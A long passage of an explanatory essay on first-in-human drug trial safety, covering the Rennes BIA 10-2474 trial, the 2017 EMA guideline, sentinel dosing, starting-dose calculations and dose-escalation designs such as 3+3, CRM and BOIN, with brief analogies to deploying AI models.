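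These rules also determined only whether the next cohort could move to a higher dose, not whether the current cohort should keep taking the drug. They covered "severe" events, which the protocol defined as those that stop a person carrying out daily activities, but set no threshold for "serious" ones, such as a death or a hospital admission. One volunteer could therefore die without triggering any of the rules. The protocol let Bial and Biotrial suspend the dose increases on other safety grounds, so any decision to stop on Sunday night depended on someone's judgement.

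If a rule had required all dosing to stop after one serious reaction possibly linked to the drug, it would have applied as soon as the first man entered hospital. Staff would not have needed a diagnosis, or a call to the ward on Monday morning, to apply it. The other five men would have taken 250 mg each in total instead of 300 mg.

Nobody can say how much stopping on Sunday night would have helped the other five volunteers. They had already taken the amount that killed the first man, and the drug would have stayed in their bodies for some time. But the ANSM committee wrote that the toxicity appeared "as if something gave way" at a particular dose or concentration. If there was such a threshold, the sixth dose may have carried some of them over it. Stopping would also have given Biotrial a reason to examine them at once. The inspectors found that Biotrial did not arrange closer neurological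 monitoring of them even after it suspended the trial.

The committee complained of "the supremacy of rules over common sense", because Bial had stayed within every formal limit while raising the dose far beyond what the drug needed to work. The inspectors wanted clearer instructions for suspending and stopping trials. These criticisms are compatible because they apply to decisions made on different timescales. Bial and Biotrial had 19 days between the end of the 20 mg cohort and the start of the next, enough time to think about the pharmacology. Biotrial's staff had one night to decide whether to give the sixth dose, and a rule written months earlier would have served them better than their judgement did.

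### How the 2017 guideline staggers exposure

France tightened its own rules in March 2016, and European regulators included the French provisions on stopping rules in their revised guideline. The European Medicines Agency adopted the guideline in July 2017, and it took effect on 1 February 2018. It applies to all new chemical and biological drugs, so a company can no longer avoid staggered dosing just by judging its drug to be low-risk.

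By default, one person, called the sentinel, now takes a single dose of the active drug before anyone else in the cohort does. The agency expects this in every single-dose and repeated-dose cohort, and a company that wants to omit it must give a scientific reason. In the Rennes trial, one of the fourteen cohorts had a sentinel.

The agency also lists situations in which sentinels may become useful late in a trial, even if earlier cohorts went well. These include doses at which a small increase has a large effect, doses that nearly saturate the drug's target, blood levels that rise faster than the dose, and worrying signs that don't meet a stopping rule. At least two of these applied to the 50 mg cohort in Rennes, because the drug had already saturated its target at 5 mg and its blood levels were rising faster than the dose.

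The agency sets no standard observation period. For repeated-dose cohorts, it also does not say whether the sentinel should be ahead by one dose or by a whole course. A company could comply with the guideline by waiting a day after the sentinel's first 50 mg dose, finding the volunteer healthy, and then dosing the rest of the cohort. The ANSM committee had also recommended staggering repeated-dose cohorts, but it did not specify an interval.

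In Rennes, the cumulative review that the agency requires before each new cohort would have reminded the people deciding on the 50 mg dose of the blurred vision at 10 mg. They might have made the same decision anyway, since the symptom had not recurred at 20 mg.

The protocol must state how many volunteers need to complete their planned visits before a review can go ahead. The relevant part of the review still includes anyone who drops out after even one dose. Safety data must always arrive on time, but the agency sometimes accepts a reduced set of blood measurements. That concession is hard to reconcile with Rennes, where the missing measurements from the 20 mg cohort might have shown that the drug was accumulating. The ANSM committee wanted trials to wait for the blood measurements from each dose before moving to the next.

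The Rennes trial also shows why the agency makes a review harder to shorten than to lengthen. The trial's ethics committee asked to check the volunteers' information sheets again once the later doses were known, but Biotrial declined, saying the schedule was very tight. Volunteers in the repeated-dose part were told their own dose orally and never received the planned dose range in writing.

If a dose level meets a stopping rule for escalation, any further cohort must take a lower dose. This prevents a company from repeating the dose until a cohort happens to come through unharmed. If a dose seriously injures one person in ten, for example, six people have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of all escaping injury, so a second cohort would more likely than not make a dose that had already hurt someone look safe.

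### Its stopping rules, and who applies them

The agency wants the protocol to include unambiguous stopping rules for each of these decisions:

- ending the trial altogether;
- stopping the drug for one person, at any time;
- stopping within a cohort, both while people are starting at intervals and during repeated dosing;
- moving to the next part of the trial, for example from single to repeated doses;
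- raising the dose.

A company may use the same criteria for several of these rules. The Rennes trial lacked the rule for stopping within a cohort during repeated dosing.

Under the revised guideline, dosing stops after one serious reaction, or after two severe reactions in the same cohort of healthy volunteers, even if they affect different parts of the body. In Rennes, the threshold was four severe events of the same kind, so three volunteers with severe headaches and three with severe vomiting would not have reached it.

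The agency asks companies to consider further criteria that could reveal problems earlier. Reviewers might keep a running count of moderate reactions, and note whether several occur in one person or resemble problems with similar drugs. They should compare each volunteer's results with that person's own earlier results as well as with the normal range. Companies should generally also set a limit on the amount of drug in the body, and apply it to the volunteer with the highest level rather than to the cohort's average. In Rennes, the companies had calculated doses from averages, although levels in the 50 mg cohort varied widely between volunteers.

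After a temporary halt, the trial may resume without a formal amendment if the review reaches a conclusion the protocol already covers. Otherwise, the company must submit an amendment that justifies the new dose and describes any additional monitoring. Companies therefore have a reason to think through the likely causes of a halt in advance, since restarting takes longer when an amendment is needed.

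Another provision addresses what happened on the Monday morning. When a severe or serious reaction occurs, the company must inform investigators and participants as soon as possible, and always before the next planned dose. Investigators also need immediate access to the codes that show who is on the drug and who is on the placebo.

The guideline is weaker on who decides doses. The protocol must name the members of any review group and state the group's powers and each member's relationship to the company, but the company need only consider including independent experts. Bial and Biotrial jointly decided the doses in the Rennes trial, and the revised guideline would still allow this.

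### How regulators and trial units received it

In September 2018, about a hundred people who run, pay for or regulate early trials met in Leuven, Belgium, to discuss the first months under the new guideline. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports the talks and audience polls. About half the audience worked for contract research companies or as consultants, and 11% represented regulators or ethics committees, so the polls mainly record the views of people who have to follow the rules.

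Those views were fairly favourable. In the final vote, 48% of 69 delegates called the guideline constructive, 51% called it both constructive and disruptive, and nobody called it only disruptive. In an earlier survey of the field, 68% of respondents reported little or no change to their stopping rules. This might mean that most trials already had better rules than the one in Rennes, but only 125 of the roughly 1,000 people approached had replied. However, the French regulator's representative listed poorly defined stopping rules and too little time to review data between cohorts among the common faults in applications.

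British and German regulators read the sentinel provision differently. Kirsty Wydenbach of the MHRA said that Britain did not require sentinels and let companies omit them with a suitable justification. The MHRA had rejected no trial for departing from the revised guideline and had noticed no effect on applications. Sarah Heil of BfArM, one of Germany's regulators, said the agency regularly objected to missing sentinels. Both positions are consistent with the text, which makes sentinels the default and allows reasoned exceptions. In practice, a company with a borderline case for omitting them could expect to win approval more easily in Britain.

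Repeated-dose trials caused the most uncertainty. Only 57% of those who answered had ever used a sentinel group in one. Delegates asked whether every dose level needed a sentinel and how long the other volunteers should wait. Asked whether a repeated-dose cohort needs a sentinel if volunteers have already tolerated the same amount as a single dose, 19% said yes, 16% said no and 65% said it depended. Breithaupt-Grögler and colleagues reported a general feeling that a sentinel is not needed in that case. By that reasoning, the Rennes cohort in which a volunteer died needed no sentinel, because people had already tolerated a single dose twice as large.

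The regulators' advice would not have fully protected the Rennes volunteers either. They recommended dosing the sentinels at least 24 to 48 hours before the others, depending on the drug's half-life, which is the time the body takes to remove half of the drug. Single 100 mg doses of BIA 10-2474 had suggested a half-life of about ten hours, so 48 hours would have seemed more than enough. With that gap, the other five would still have taken three doses each before the first man went to hospital. Some delegates came closer to the problem when they observed that harm in repeated-dose trials may appear only once the drug has reached a steady level in the body.

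National differences also give companies a choice of regulator. Of 60 people who answered, 88% said European regulators applied the guideline differently, and 89% of 66 said companies shop for the country with the lowest hurdles. The most common reason they gave was to save time. These answers are impressions of what other companies do, and nobody at the meeting presented a count of trials that had moved. When a guideline leaves the need for a sentinel and the length of the wait open to justification, volunteers' protection depends heavily on which regulator reviews the justification.

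## How drug trials choose a first dose and raise it

Staggering doses limits how many people receive a harmful one, but the harm to the first person depends on the size of the dose. Investigators control that harm through the starting dose, the size of each increase and a maximum dose, much as an AI company could through the permissions it grants a new model. Drug developers can set the starting dose by working down from the largest dose that did animals no visible harm, or up from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people. For TGN1412, the two methods give starting doses that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

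### Two starting doses for TGN1412

The first method begins with the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which animals show no harm. Sims's *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose in human* describes the steps in American guidance from 2005. Developers convert the NOAEL into a human equivalent dose, usually by body surface area instead of weight, because small animals tend to clear drugs faster relative to their weight. They take the result from the most relevant species, or by default the most sensitive one, and divide it by a safety factor of at least ten.

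Monkeys tolerated 50 mg of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight, which converts to a human equivalent dose of 16 mg/kg. A tenfold safety factor would have allowed a first dose of 1.6 mg/kg. The London volunteers received 0.1 mg/kg, 1/160 of the human equivalent dose.

This was cautious by the standard of the guidance. But a safety factor only allows for people being somewhat more sensitive than the animals, and could not correct for monkey cells that lacked the drug's target. Sims also notes that TeGenero did not adjust for differences between the species in exposure or potency.

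The second method looks for the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to do anything at all in people. It relies heavily on tests with human cells and on how tightly the drug binds to its target. One version estimates the share of receptors that the drug will occupy. If *C* is the concentration of the drug in the blood and *K* is the concentration that occupies half the receptors, the share is approximately

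*C* / (*C* + *K*).

The first dose of TGN1412 was 0.1 mg/kg, or 7 mg for a 70 kg man. In 2.5 litres of plasma, the liquid part of the blood, 7 mg gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar. *K* for TGN1412 was 1.88 nanomolar, so the dose would have occupied 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88), or 91%, of the CD28 receptors. Sims suggests that less than 10% would have been more appropriate for a drug that stimulates CD28, which means a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg.

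The other version uses the response of human T cells in the laboratory. The mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived made these cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Reaching that concentration in 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 mg, or about 0.0036 mg/kg. The table applies the occupancy formula to each dose.

| Basis for the dose | Dose (mg/kg) | CD28 receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
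| Monkey NOAEL, converted and divided by ten | 1.6 | 99% |
| Dose given in London | 0.1 | 91% |
| Lowest concentration that made human T cells multiply | 0.0036 | 26% |
| Fewer than one receptor in ten occupied | 0.001 | 9% |

The first dose in the London plan already gave 91% occupancy, and the later doses of 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg would have raised it only to between 98% and 100%. Raising the dose in steps is meant to reveal a mild effect before a severe one, but the first dose was too high for the steps to do this.

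Sims made these calculations after the trial, but the T-cell results had been published in 2003. The review *TGN1412* lists MABEL among the considerations in choosing the London dose. That claim is hard to reconcile with a dose 28 to 100 times higher than Sims's estimates.

The estimates are rough. Nobody knew how the parent antibody's potency compared with TGN1412's, and later laboratory measurements gave an occupancy of between about 45% and 80% at the London dose. The right threshold also depends on the drug. Sims accepts that 90% occupancy may be a reasonable starting point for a drug that blocks a receptor, but warns that there is no simple algorithm for using MABEL.

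The two methods can give similar doses. For ERY974, an antibody that directs T cells against tumours, MABEL gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram and the NOAEL gave 3.2, according to *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*. The developers chose a starting dose of 3 nanograms per kilogram. Agreement is reassuring because the methods draw on different evidence, and a gap as wide as the one for TGN1412 is a reason to distrust at least one of them.

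The European Medicines Agency now expects a healthy volunteer's first dose to produce exposure below the level at which the drug is pharmacologically active, unless the company has a robust scientific case for a higher dose. The company may use either method to calculate the dose. The safety factor should reflect how novel the drug is, how long its effects last, how relevant the test animals were to humans and how well doctors can monitor the organs at risk.

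### Raising the dose, and where to stop

The Rennes trial used both of the usual kinds of escalation. In single ascending doses, each cohort takes the drug once, and in multiple ascending doses, each cohort takes a repeated course. The agency wants the single doses to have already covered the drug levels expected during a repeated course. Bial could have claimed to meet that condition in Rennes, but the condition protects volunteers only if the forecast of how much the drug will accumulate is right.

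The protocol must state the largest permitted increase between cohorts, as a multiple of the previous dose or exposure, and the maximum number of cohorts. The agency advises smaller increases when blood levels rise faster than the dose. Each increase should also reflect how steeply the effect rises with dose and whether doctors could spot harm before it became irreversible.

If a drug's effect rises steeply with dose, investigators can see little effect at one dose and most of the maximum effect at the next. Suppose a dose *D* produces a share of the drug's maximum effect equal to *D*^*h* / (*D*^*h* + *M*^*h*), where *M* is the dose with half the maximum effect and *h* sets the steepness. Tripling the dose from 0.58*M* to 1.73*M* raises the effect from 37% to 63% of the maximum if *h* is 1, but from 10% to 90% if *h* is 4.

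A lower first dose makes a trial longer. If each step multiplies the dose by *k*, the number of steps from the first dose to the last is log(last/first) / log(*k*), rounded up. With doublings, TGN1412 would have needed 6 steps to reach 5 mg/kg from 0.1 mg/kg, and 13 from 0.001 mg/kg. The Royal Statistical Society reports that TeGenero planned to observe each cohort for 14 days before dosing the next, so the lower start would have added 14 weeks. Larger steps at the bottom of the range, where nobody expects an effect, would reduce the delay. TeGenero's own steps were fivefold, fourfold and two-and-a-half-fold, and the Society wanted protocols to justify the step sizes they used.

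Sims also suggests splitting one person's dose over several days, for example 10% on the first, 30% on the second and 60% on the third. This protects the sentinel as well as the people who follow, if the reaction appears within a day.

Each part of a trial also needs a preset maximum exposure, which the company may not exceed without a formal amendment. For healthy volunteers, the maximum should generally lie within the range where the drug has its intended effect, and should take account of the point at which the drug has fully blocked or activated its target. The agency allows higher exposure if the company can justify it. A maximum chosen under the general rule might have ended the Rennes trial well below 50 mg.

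### The 3+3 rule in cancer trials

First trials of cancer drugs usually enrol patients, many of whom no longer respond to standard treatment. Investigators look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which the rate of dose-limiting toxicity stays within an accepted level. A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect that the protocol lists in advance as severe enough to count against the dose, usually grade 3 or higher on a scale where grade 5 is death.

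The traditional procedure is the 3+3 rule. Three patients take a dose, and what happens next depends on how many have a dose-limiting toxicity:

- If none does, the next three patients take the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial goes up only if none of those three has a toxicity.
- If two or more do, in the first three or among all six, the trial stops going up.

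Investigators then usually add patients at the next lower dose until six have received it, and accept it as the maximum tolerated dose if no more than one of the six has a toxicity.

The chance of going up follows from the true toxicity rate, *p*, if patients react independently. All three of the first patients escape with probability (1−*p*)³. Exactly one of them has a toxicity with probability 3*p*(1−*p*)², because any of the three could be the one, and the next three then all escape with probability (1−*p*)³. Adding the two routes gives

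(1−*p*)³ + 3*p*(1−*p*)²(1−*p*)³.

| True toxicity rate | No toxicity in the first three | One in the first three, none in the next | Chance of going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.0% | 2.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Cui (2026), who derives the formula in *The Statistical Compass*, objects that the rule does not require its users to state the toxicity rate they are aiming for. Cui does not object in itself to a near-even chance of raising the dose when the true toxicity rate is 30%, since some trials may accept that. One more toxicity among six patients can reverse the decision.

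The rule can let a harmful dose through or stop a trial too early. A dose that harms half of those who take it has about a one-in-six chance of passing. A dose with a 10% toxicity rate has a 90.6% chance of passing, so a trial that must get past four such doses in a row will stop early about a third of the time (1 − 0.906⁴).

### Escalation with a statistical model

The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses the results from every dose so far, whereas the 3+3 rule uses only those at the current dose to decide whether to go up. Statisticians begin with a family of curves that relate dose to toxicity, and weight each curve by how plausible they judge it to be. After each cohort, they update the weights using Bayes' rule and estimate the toxicity of every dose. The next cohort receives the dose whose estimate is closest to a declared target, though trial rules typically forbid skipping an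 untested dose.

The table below shows a simplified case with a target of 30% and three possible curves, all equally plausible at the start. The first three patients take dose 2.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild curve | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Medium curve | 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Harsh curve | 20% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Estimate after one toxicity in three | 13% | 22% | 34% | 48% |
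| Estimate after two toxicities in three | 16% | 25% | 38% | 53% |

The probability of one toxicity in three patients is 24% under the mild curve, 38% under the medium curve and 44% under the harsh one. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives the curves new weights of 23%, 36% and 41%, and the fourth row shows the resulting weighted averages. Dose 3 now has the estimated toxicity risk closest to 30%, so the next cohort receives it, whereas the 3+3 rule would require three more patients at dose 2. Even after two toxicities in three patients, the recommendation is to stay at dose 2, because its toxicity risk is no higher than 30% under any of the assumed curves. Real trials use a much wider range of curves, but their early decisions also depend on the statisticians' assumptions.

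The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) does without a curve. Statisticians set a target, say 30%, along with a rate that is clearly below it (18%) and one that is clearly above it (42%). The likelihood of *x* toxicities among *n* patients at a true rate *q* is proportional to *q*^*x*(1−*q*)^(*n*−*x*). The trial goes up when 18% explains the results better than 30% does. Setting the two likelihoods equal and solving for *x*/*n* gives the boundary:

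ln(0.82/0.70) / ln[(0.30 × 0.82)/(0.18 × 0.70)] ≈ 0.236.

The same calculation with 42% gives 35.9%. Staff raise the dose if at most 23.6% of patients at the current dose have had a toxicity, lower it if at least 35.9% have, and otherwise keep it the same. They can look up the decision on a printed card.

With this target, BOIN matches the 3+3 rule's decision after no toxicities in three patients, after one in three and after one in six. After two in six, a 3+3 trial stops raising the dose, while a BOIN trial treats more patients at the same dose. BOIN trials also continue to a preset number of patients and can return to a dose they have left. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* (Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes one exception, which is that the trial abandons a dose and all higher ones if at least three patients have taken that dose and the probability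 that its toxicity rate exceeds the target is above 95%. At a 30% target, three toxicities in three patients would be enough, but two would not.

Basic BOIN also does not count toxicities that appear after the assessment period. The TITE-BOIN variant partially counts patients who are still under observation, based on how long they have been observed, so a trial can sometimes continue before every result is in. It suspends enrolment when more than half of the results at the current dose are pending.

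### How the designs perform

Statisticians compare these designs by simulating thousands of trials in which they know the true toxicity of each dose. *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies for FSGS*, a paper on a kidney disease, reports 10,000 simulated trials. In one scenario, the four doses had toxicity rates of 0%, 30%, 40% and 60%, and the second was the correct choice. CRM trials ended on it 62% of the time, compared with 35% for 3+3 trials. Half of the 3+3 trials ended on the dose with no toxicity, but CRM trials ended on a dose that was too toxic more often, 27% of the time compared with 15%. The CRM also identified the correct dose more often in the other three scenarios.

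A 30% target toxicity rate puts the 3+3 rule at a disadvantage, because the rule in effect targets a lower rate. In *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs*, Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016) estimated that implicit target at 17% to about 20%, depending on the version of the rule. They set the target for the model-based designs at 20% to match. The CRM, BOIN and similar designs still assigned the largest shares of patients to the maximum tolerated dose. A rule that uses groups of five matched their accuracy on two of the three toxicity curves, but it needed more patients.

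The 3+3 rule is not reliably safer, either. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* reports simulations of a trial combining treatments. The 3+3 rule used fewer patients than a version of the CRM, but it led to an unsafe recommendation 31% of the time, compared with 21% for the CRM version.

Some of the CRM's advantage disappears in small trials. Hinsley (2019) simulated trials with only three dose levels and at most 18 patients in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 46% of the time on average, and the CRM between 36% and 49%, depending on the cohort size and starting assumptions. Uncertainty remains even in larger trials with newer methods. In simulations for *BE-BOIN*, a recent extension of BOIN, the four designs compared found the right dose between 52% and 56% of the time on average,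 in trials that often enrolled more than 70 patients.

Most cancer trials still use the old rule. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) found it in 74% of trials published from 2020 to 2022, down from 88% in an earlier review. It also reports that many practitioners regard model-based decisions as a black box. BOIN is easier to follow, and the FDA endorsed it as fit for purpose in 2021. But *Introduction of accelerated BOIN design and facilitation of its application* (2023) reports resistance to its larger samples and longer trials.

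Investigators can calculate before a trial how often any given design will lead them to a dose that is too high or too low. Ursino, Villacampa and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT-DEFINE explanation and elaboration*, note that fewer than 40% of dose-finding protocols reported these error rates. Their checklist for protocols includes the rates, along with the starting dose, the planned dose levels, whether the trial may skip any, the interval between participants and the criteria for each decision.

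### Why healthy volunteers are different

The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to seek a maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers. To find that dose, investigators generally have to raise the dose until some participants suffer serious side effects. A cancer patient may have a reason to accept this, because doctors expect both the benefit and the toxicity of chemotherapy to rise with the dose. A healthy volunteer has no disease to treat, and the trial can stop once it has covered the doses likely to be useful. The case for seeking the maximum tolerated dose is weakening even in cancer, since the benefit of some newer immune drugs levels off well below that dose.

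The Royal Statistical Society thought TeGenero's plan for TGN1412 resembled a search for the maximum tolerated dose and was suited to a drug whose basic safety was already fairly certain. For a new kind of drug without an adequate animal model, the Society wanted the first trial designed mainly to detect danger.

The stopping rules for healthy volunteers are correspondingly stricter. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in 30% of people. Under the agency's rule, one such reaction halts dosing, so a cohort of six would complete dosing without a halt only 12% of the time (0.7⁶). If patients had dose-limiting toxicities at the same rate, a 3+3 trial would move to a higher dose 49% of the time. At a rate of 10%, the probabilities are 53% for the cohort of six and 91% for the 3+3 trial.

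## How often sentinel dosing catches harm

No published study appears to count how often a sentinel's reaction has stopped the rest of a cohort from being dosed. Anyone judging the practice must rely on how often new drugs seriously harm volunteers and how likely that harm is to show up in one person.

Serious drug reactions are rare in healthy volunteers. In 2015, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues published figures from a research unit owned by Pfizer. Of 11,028 healthy people who took a study drug in non-cancer trials, 34 (0.31%) had a serious adverse event, and none died or had a life-threatening one. Bonate and colleagues report that 11 of these events were related to the drug, or about one per thousand volunteers. Another seven were related to study procedures such as taking samples, and 16 had other causes, such as dengue fever (Penn Today).

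Other counts are similarly low. A systematic review by Johnson and colleagues covered 475 trials with 27,185 participants, and the median trial had no serious events. Bonate and colleagues cite that review for a total of 15 serious events among 9,747 volunteers, or 0.15 per 100. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials* covers 65 trials that one unit in Leeds ran from 2016 to 2021. More than half of the 3,194 participants reported some adverse event, but there were only 15 serious events, or 0.47 per 100 participants, including those not caused by the drug. First-in-human trials had fewer adverse events than the unit's other trials, perhaps because they start with doses too low to have much effect.

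These rates apply only to healthy volunteers. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* pooled 170 trials in children with cancer and found that the treatment killed about 2% of patients.

### The chance that one person reveals a harm

Suppose a drug seriously harms a share *p* of the people who take it. If people react independently, *n* people all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one of them reveals the harm is

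1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To be useful, a sentinel must also spare other people from harm. Suppose six people in a cohort are due to receive the drug, and each has probability *p* of being harmed by it. If the sentinel is harmed and staff stop, they prevent an average of 5*p* injuries among the other five. Compared with dosing all six at once, using a sentinel therefore prevents an average of 5*p*² injuries per cohort.

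| Share of people harmed | Chance that one person reveals it | Chance that six people reveal it | People needed for a 95% chance | Injuries one sentinel prevents per 100 cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 98% | 5 | 125 |
| 30% | 30% | 88% | 9 | 45 |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 29 | 5 |
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 299 | 0.05 |

The number of injuries a sentinel prevents is proportional to the square of the harm's rate, so if a harm is one-tenth as common, a sentinel prevents one-hundredth as many injuries. Staff can prevent more injuries by dosing everyone in the cohort one at a time and stopping at the first injury. For a harm that affects 10% of people dosed, this prevents 13 injuries per 100 cohorts instead of 5, but each cohort needs five waits instead of one.

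The table assumes that the harm appears and staff recognise it before the observation period ends. If this happens in only a share *q* of cases, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. For TGN1412, *p* and *q* were both close to 1 with a one-day wait. For BIA 10-2474 at 50 mg a day, *p* was high but *q* was close to zero.

Reviewers can also ask how common a harm might still be when nobody has shown it. The usual answer is the 95% upper bound, the rate at which *n* people would all escape only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately

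*p* = 3/*n*.

The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound on the rate of a reaction nobody has had yet by dividing three by the number of people who have taken the drug. If 300 people take it without a serious reaction, the true rate is probably below 1%. The rule is crude for small groups. For six people it gives 50%, while the exact bound is 39%. For a single person the exact bound is 95%, so a drug that injures most people who take it could still leave one sentinel participant healthy.

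Pooling trials increases *n*, but the bound then applies to the average across the drugs tested, not to any single drug. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) combined 12 of Bayer's trials from 2006 to 2019, in which 370 men took an active drug. A group of that size with no serious reactions would give an upper bound of 0.8% on the average rate for those 12 drugs, but a new drug's rate could be higher.

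The bound also covers only the exposure that people had. In Rennes, 84 people had taken BIA 10-2474 without serious harm, which gives a bound of 3.6%. The next cohort took a higher repeated dose, which made five of six ill. An AI model can handle thousands of requests from its first users in a day, so *n* can be much larger than in a drug trial. The bound would still cover only the kinds of work those users gave the model, with the permissions it had at the time.

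### Why a low average rate does not settle the matter

Sentinels can be useful even when the serious reaction rate is only one in a thousand, depending on how the harm is spread across drugs. Two invented cases show how much the spread matters.

In the first case, every new drug seriously harms one person in a thousand. A sentinel then prevents 5 × 0.001² injuries per cohort, or one injury in 200,000 cohorts. In the second case, one drug in a thousand seriously harms everyone who takes it and the others harm nobody. The average rate of harm is the same, but a sentinel now prevents one injury in 200 cohorts, which is a thousand times as many.

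Real drugs lie somewhere between these extremes, and the studies of average rates cannot show where, because they combine many drugs. TGN1412 was a drug of the second kind, and such drugs are the main reason to use sentinels, however safe the typical trial is.

### The dispute over routine sentinels

Bonate and colleagues, writing for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, want companies and regulators to decide case by case whether a drug needs a sentinel. They argue that a blanket requirement adds delay and cost to trials that carry little risk. One of their examples is a prodrug, which the body converts into another drug, when that drug is already on the market. They also complain that American ethics committees sometimes demand sentinels when the FDA has not asked for them.

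In a press release about the statement, the American College of Clinical Pharmacology called widespread sentinel dosing "typically found to be unnecessary". That claim is too strong without a count of how often sentinel dosing has caught harm. Sentinel dosing will look unnecessary whenever the sentinel stays well, even if the risk was real.

If new drugs seriously harm one volunteer in a thousand on average, such a count would need to cover about 3,000 sentinels for a 95% chance of including even one serious reaction. The Leeds unit ran 65 trials in six years, so several units would have to pool their records. They would also need to include milder reactions in sentinels that led staff to lower the dose or wait longer, which may well be more common than serious ones.

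The records should also include false alarms. In Emanuel's figures, 23 of the 34 serious events were unrelated to the drug, so a trial that stopped for every serious event would usually stop unnecessarily. But there was only one such unrelated event for every 480 participants, so false alarms would seldom delay a trial at the sentinel stage.

Bonate and colleagues' more serious objection is that sentinels give false reassurance. Since serious events are rare, the sentinel will almost always be fine, and reviewers may then relax about a drug that could still harm others. Suppose reviewers initially give a drug a 1% chance of harming everyone, a 9% chance of harming one person in ten and a 90% chance of harming nobody. If the sentinel stays well, the second possibility falls only from 9% to 8.3%, so they would be wrong to treat the result as proof of safety. But they can rule out the first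 possibility, which would have injured the whole cohort.

Sentinel dosing is useful against harms that are common, fast and severe, but other safeguards have to deal with the rest. Bonate and colleagues prefer to rely on better laboratory work, careful choice of doses and closer monitoring. Those measures can also protect the sentinel, but they depend on understanding the drug.

Many new drugs would need a sentinel even under the approach Bonate and colleagues propose. They list 13 warning signs, including a new mechanism of action, low specificity for the intended target, a steep rise in effect with dose, permanent binding to the target and doubt about whether the test animals resemble humans. They do not rank the signs or say how many are enough to require a sentinel. If one is enough, every drug with a new mechanism of action would need a sentinel. TGN1412 had several of the signs, and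 BIA 10-2474 had at least low specificity.

*Designing integrated early-phase protocols to reduce substantial modifications* (Schultz-Heienbrok, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite default. It reports a consensus among German regulators, ethics committees, companies and trial units that a sentinel is generally appropriate in any cohort, and that a protocol should justify leaving one out on grounds of risk. A company testing a prodrug of an approved medicine could probably omit the sentinel under either approach. The two approaches would differ more for borderline drugs, where the outcome may depend on who has to make the case. Bonate and colleagues describe the European guideline as allowing no flexibility over whether to use sentinels, but the guideline does permit reasoned exceptions.

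The German group also distinguishes two reasons for spacing out the rest of the cohort after the sentinel. "Safety staggering" leaves time to watch each person, and suits drugs whose pharmacology suggests serious events soon after dosing. "Organisational staggering" ensures that staff never face more emergencies at once than they can handle. The ten-minute gaps in London served, at best, the organisational purpose.

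*Sentinel dosing: A proposed algorithm to guide decision making* (Heuberger, Jongh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decision tree for determining which cohorts need a sentinel. Senior scientists at the largest Dutch trial companies designed it after consulting members of the ethics committee that reviews most early drug trials in the Netherlands. The user considers the trial's design, the drug's properties, and the results of earlier laboratory, animal and human studies. The answer can differ between cohorts in the same trial. Three Dutch trial units have used the decision tree since 2024 for trials they submit to the ethics committee.

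The algorithm should make decisions more consistent and make it harder for a company to drop a sentinel just to save time. But the algorithm is based on expert judgement, so using it consistently will not show whether the experts chose the right cohorts. The units could find out by publishing what happened to their sentinels.

Hinder and Sinha (2025), in *Letter to the editor of the Brit J Clin Pharmacol on Heuberger*, suggest two additions. The first is whether a drug blocks or activates its target. The maximum effect of blocking is more predictable, because a target cannot be more than fully blocked, whereas the consequences of activating one are harder to foresee. This factor would have counted against TGN1412. The second is whether the human body might turn the drug into substances that animals do not produce and that build up only over repeated doses.

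### How far ahead the sentinel should be

The second suggestion affects how long to wait as well as whether to wait. FDA slides describe a drug that people tolerated well as a single dose but that caused moderate to severe skin reactions with repeated doses. The company halted development. A sentinel one dose ahead of the others might have revealed little.

In *First‐In‐Human Study to Assess the Pharmacokinetics and Safety of DS‐6016a*, each volunteer received a single injection. Two people in each cohort of eight went first, one on the drug and one on a placebo, and staff dosed the other six if no safety concern appeared within 24 hours. The wait was meant to catch immediate reactions. To catch slower ones, investigators monitored each cohort for 14 days and reviewed the data before moving to the next dose level.

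In *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch*, volunteers received an antifungal drug for seven days. In the first two cohorts, the sentinel pair completed all seven days before the other six people began. This design would reveal a harm that takes five days to develop, if the one sentinel on the drug was susceptible to it.

Sentinel dosing also lengthens a trial. A one-day wait in each of the six DS-6016a cohorts adds six days. If every cohort completed its 14 days of monitoring before the next began, the gaps between cohorts took at least 70 days, so the sentinels added little by comparison. Full-course sentinels in six seven-day cohorts would add 42 days. The complaint about delay is therefore weak for the usual one-day wait but stronger for the long waits needed to catch delayed harms.

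### A gene therapy trial with six weeks between patients
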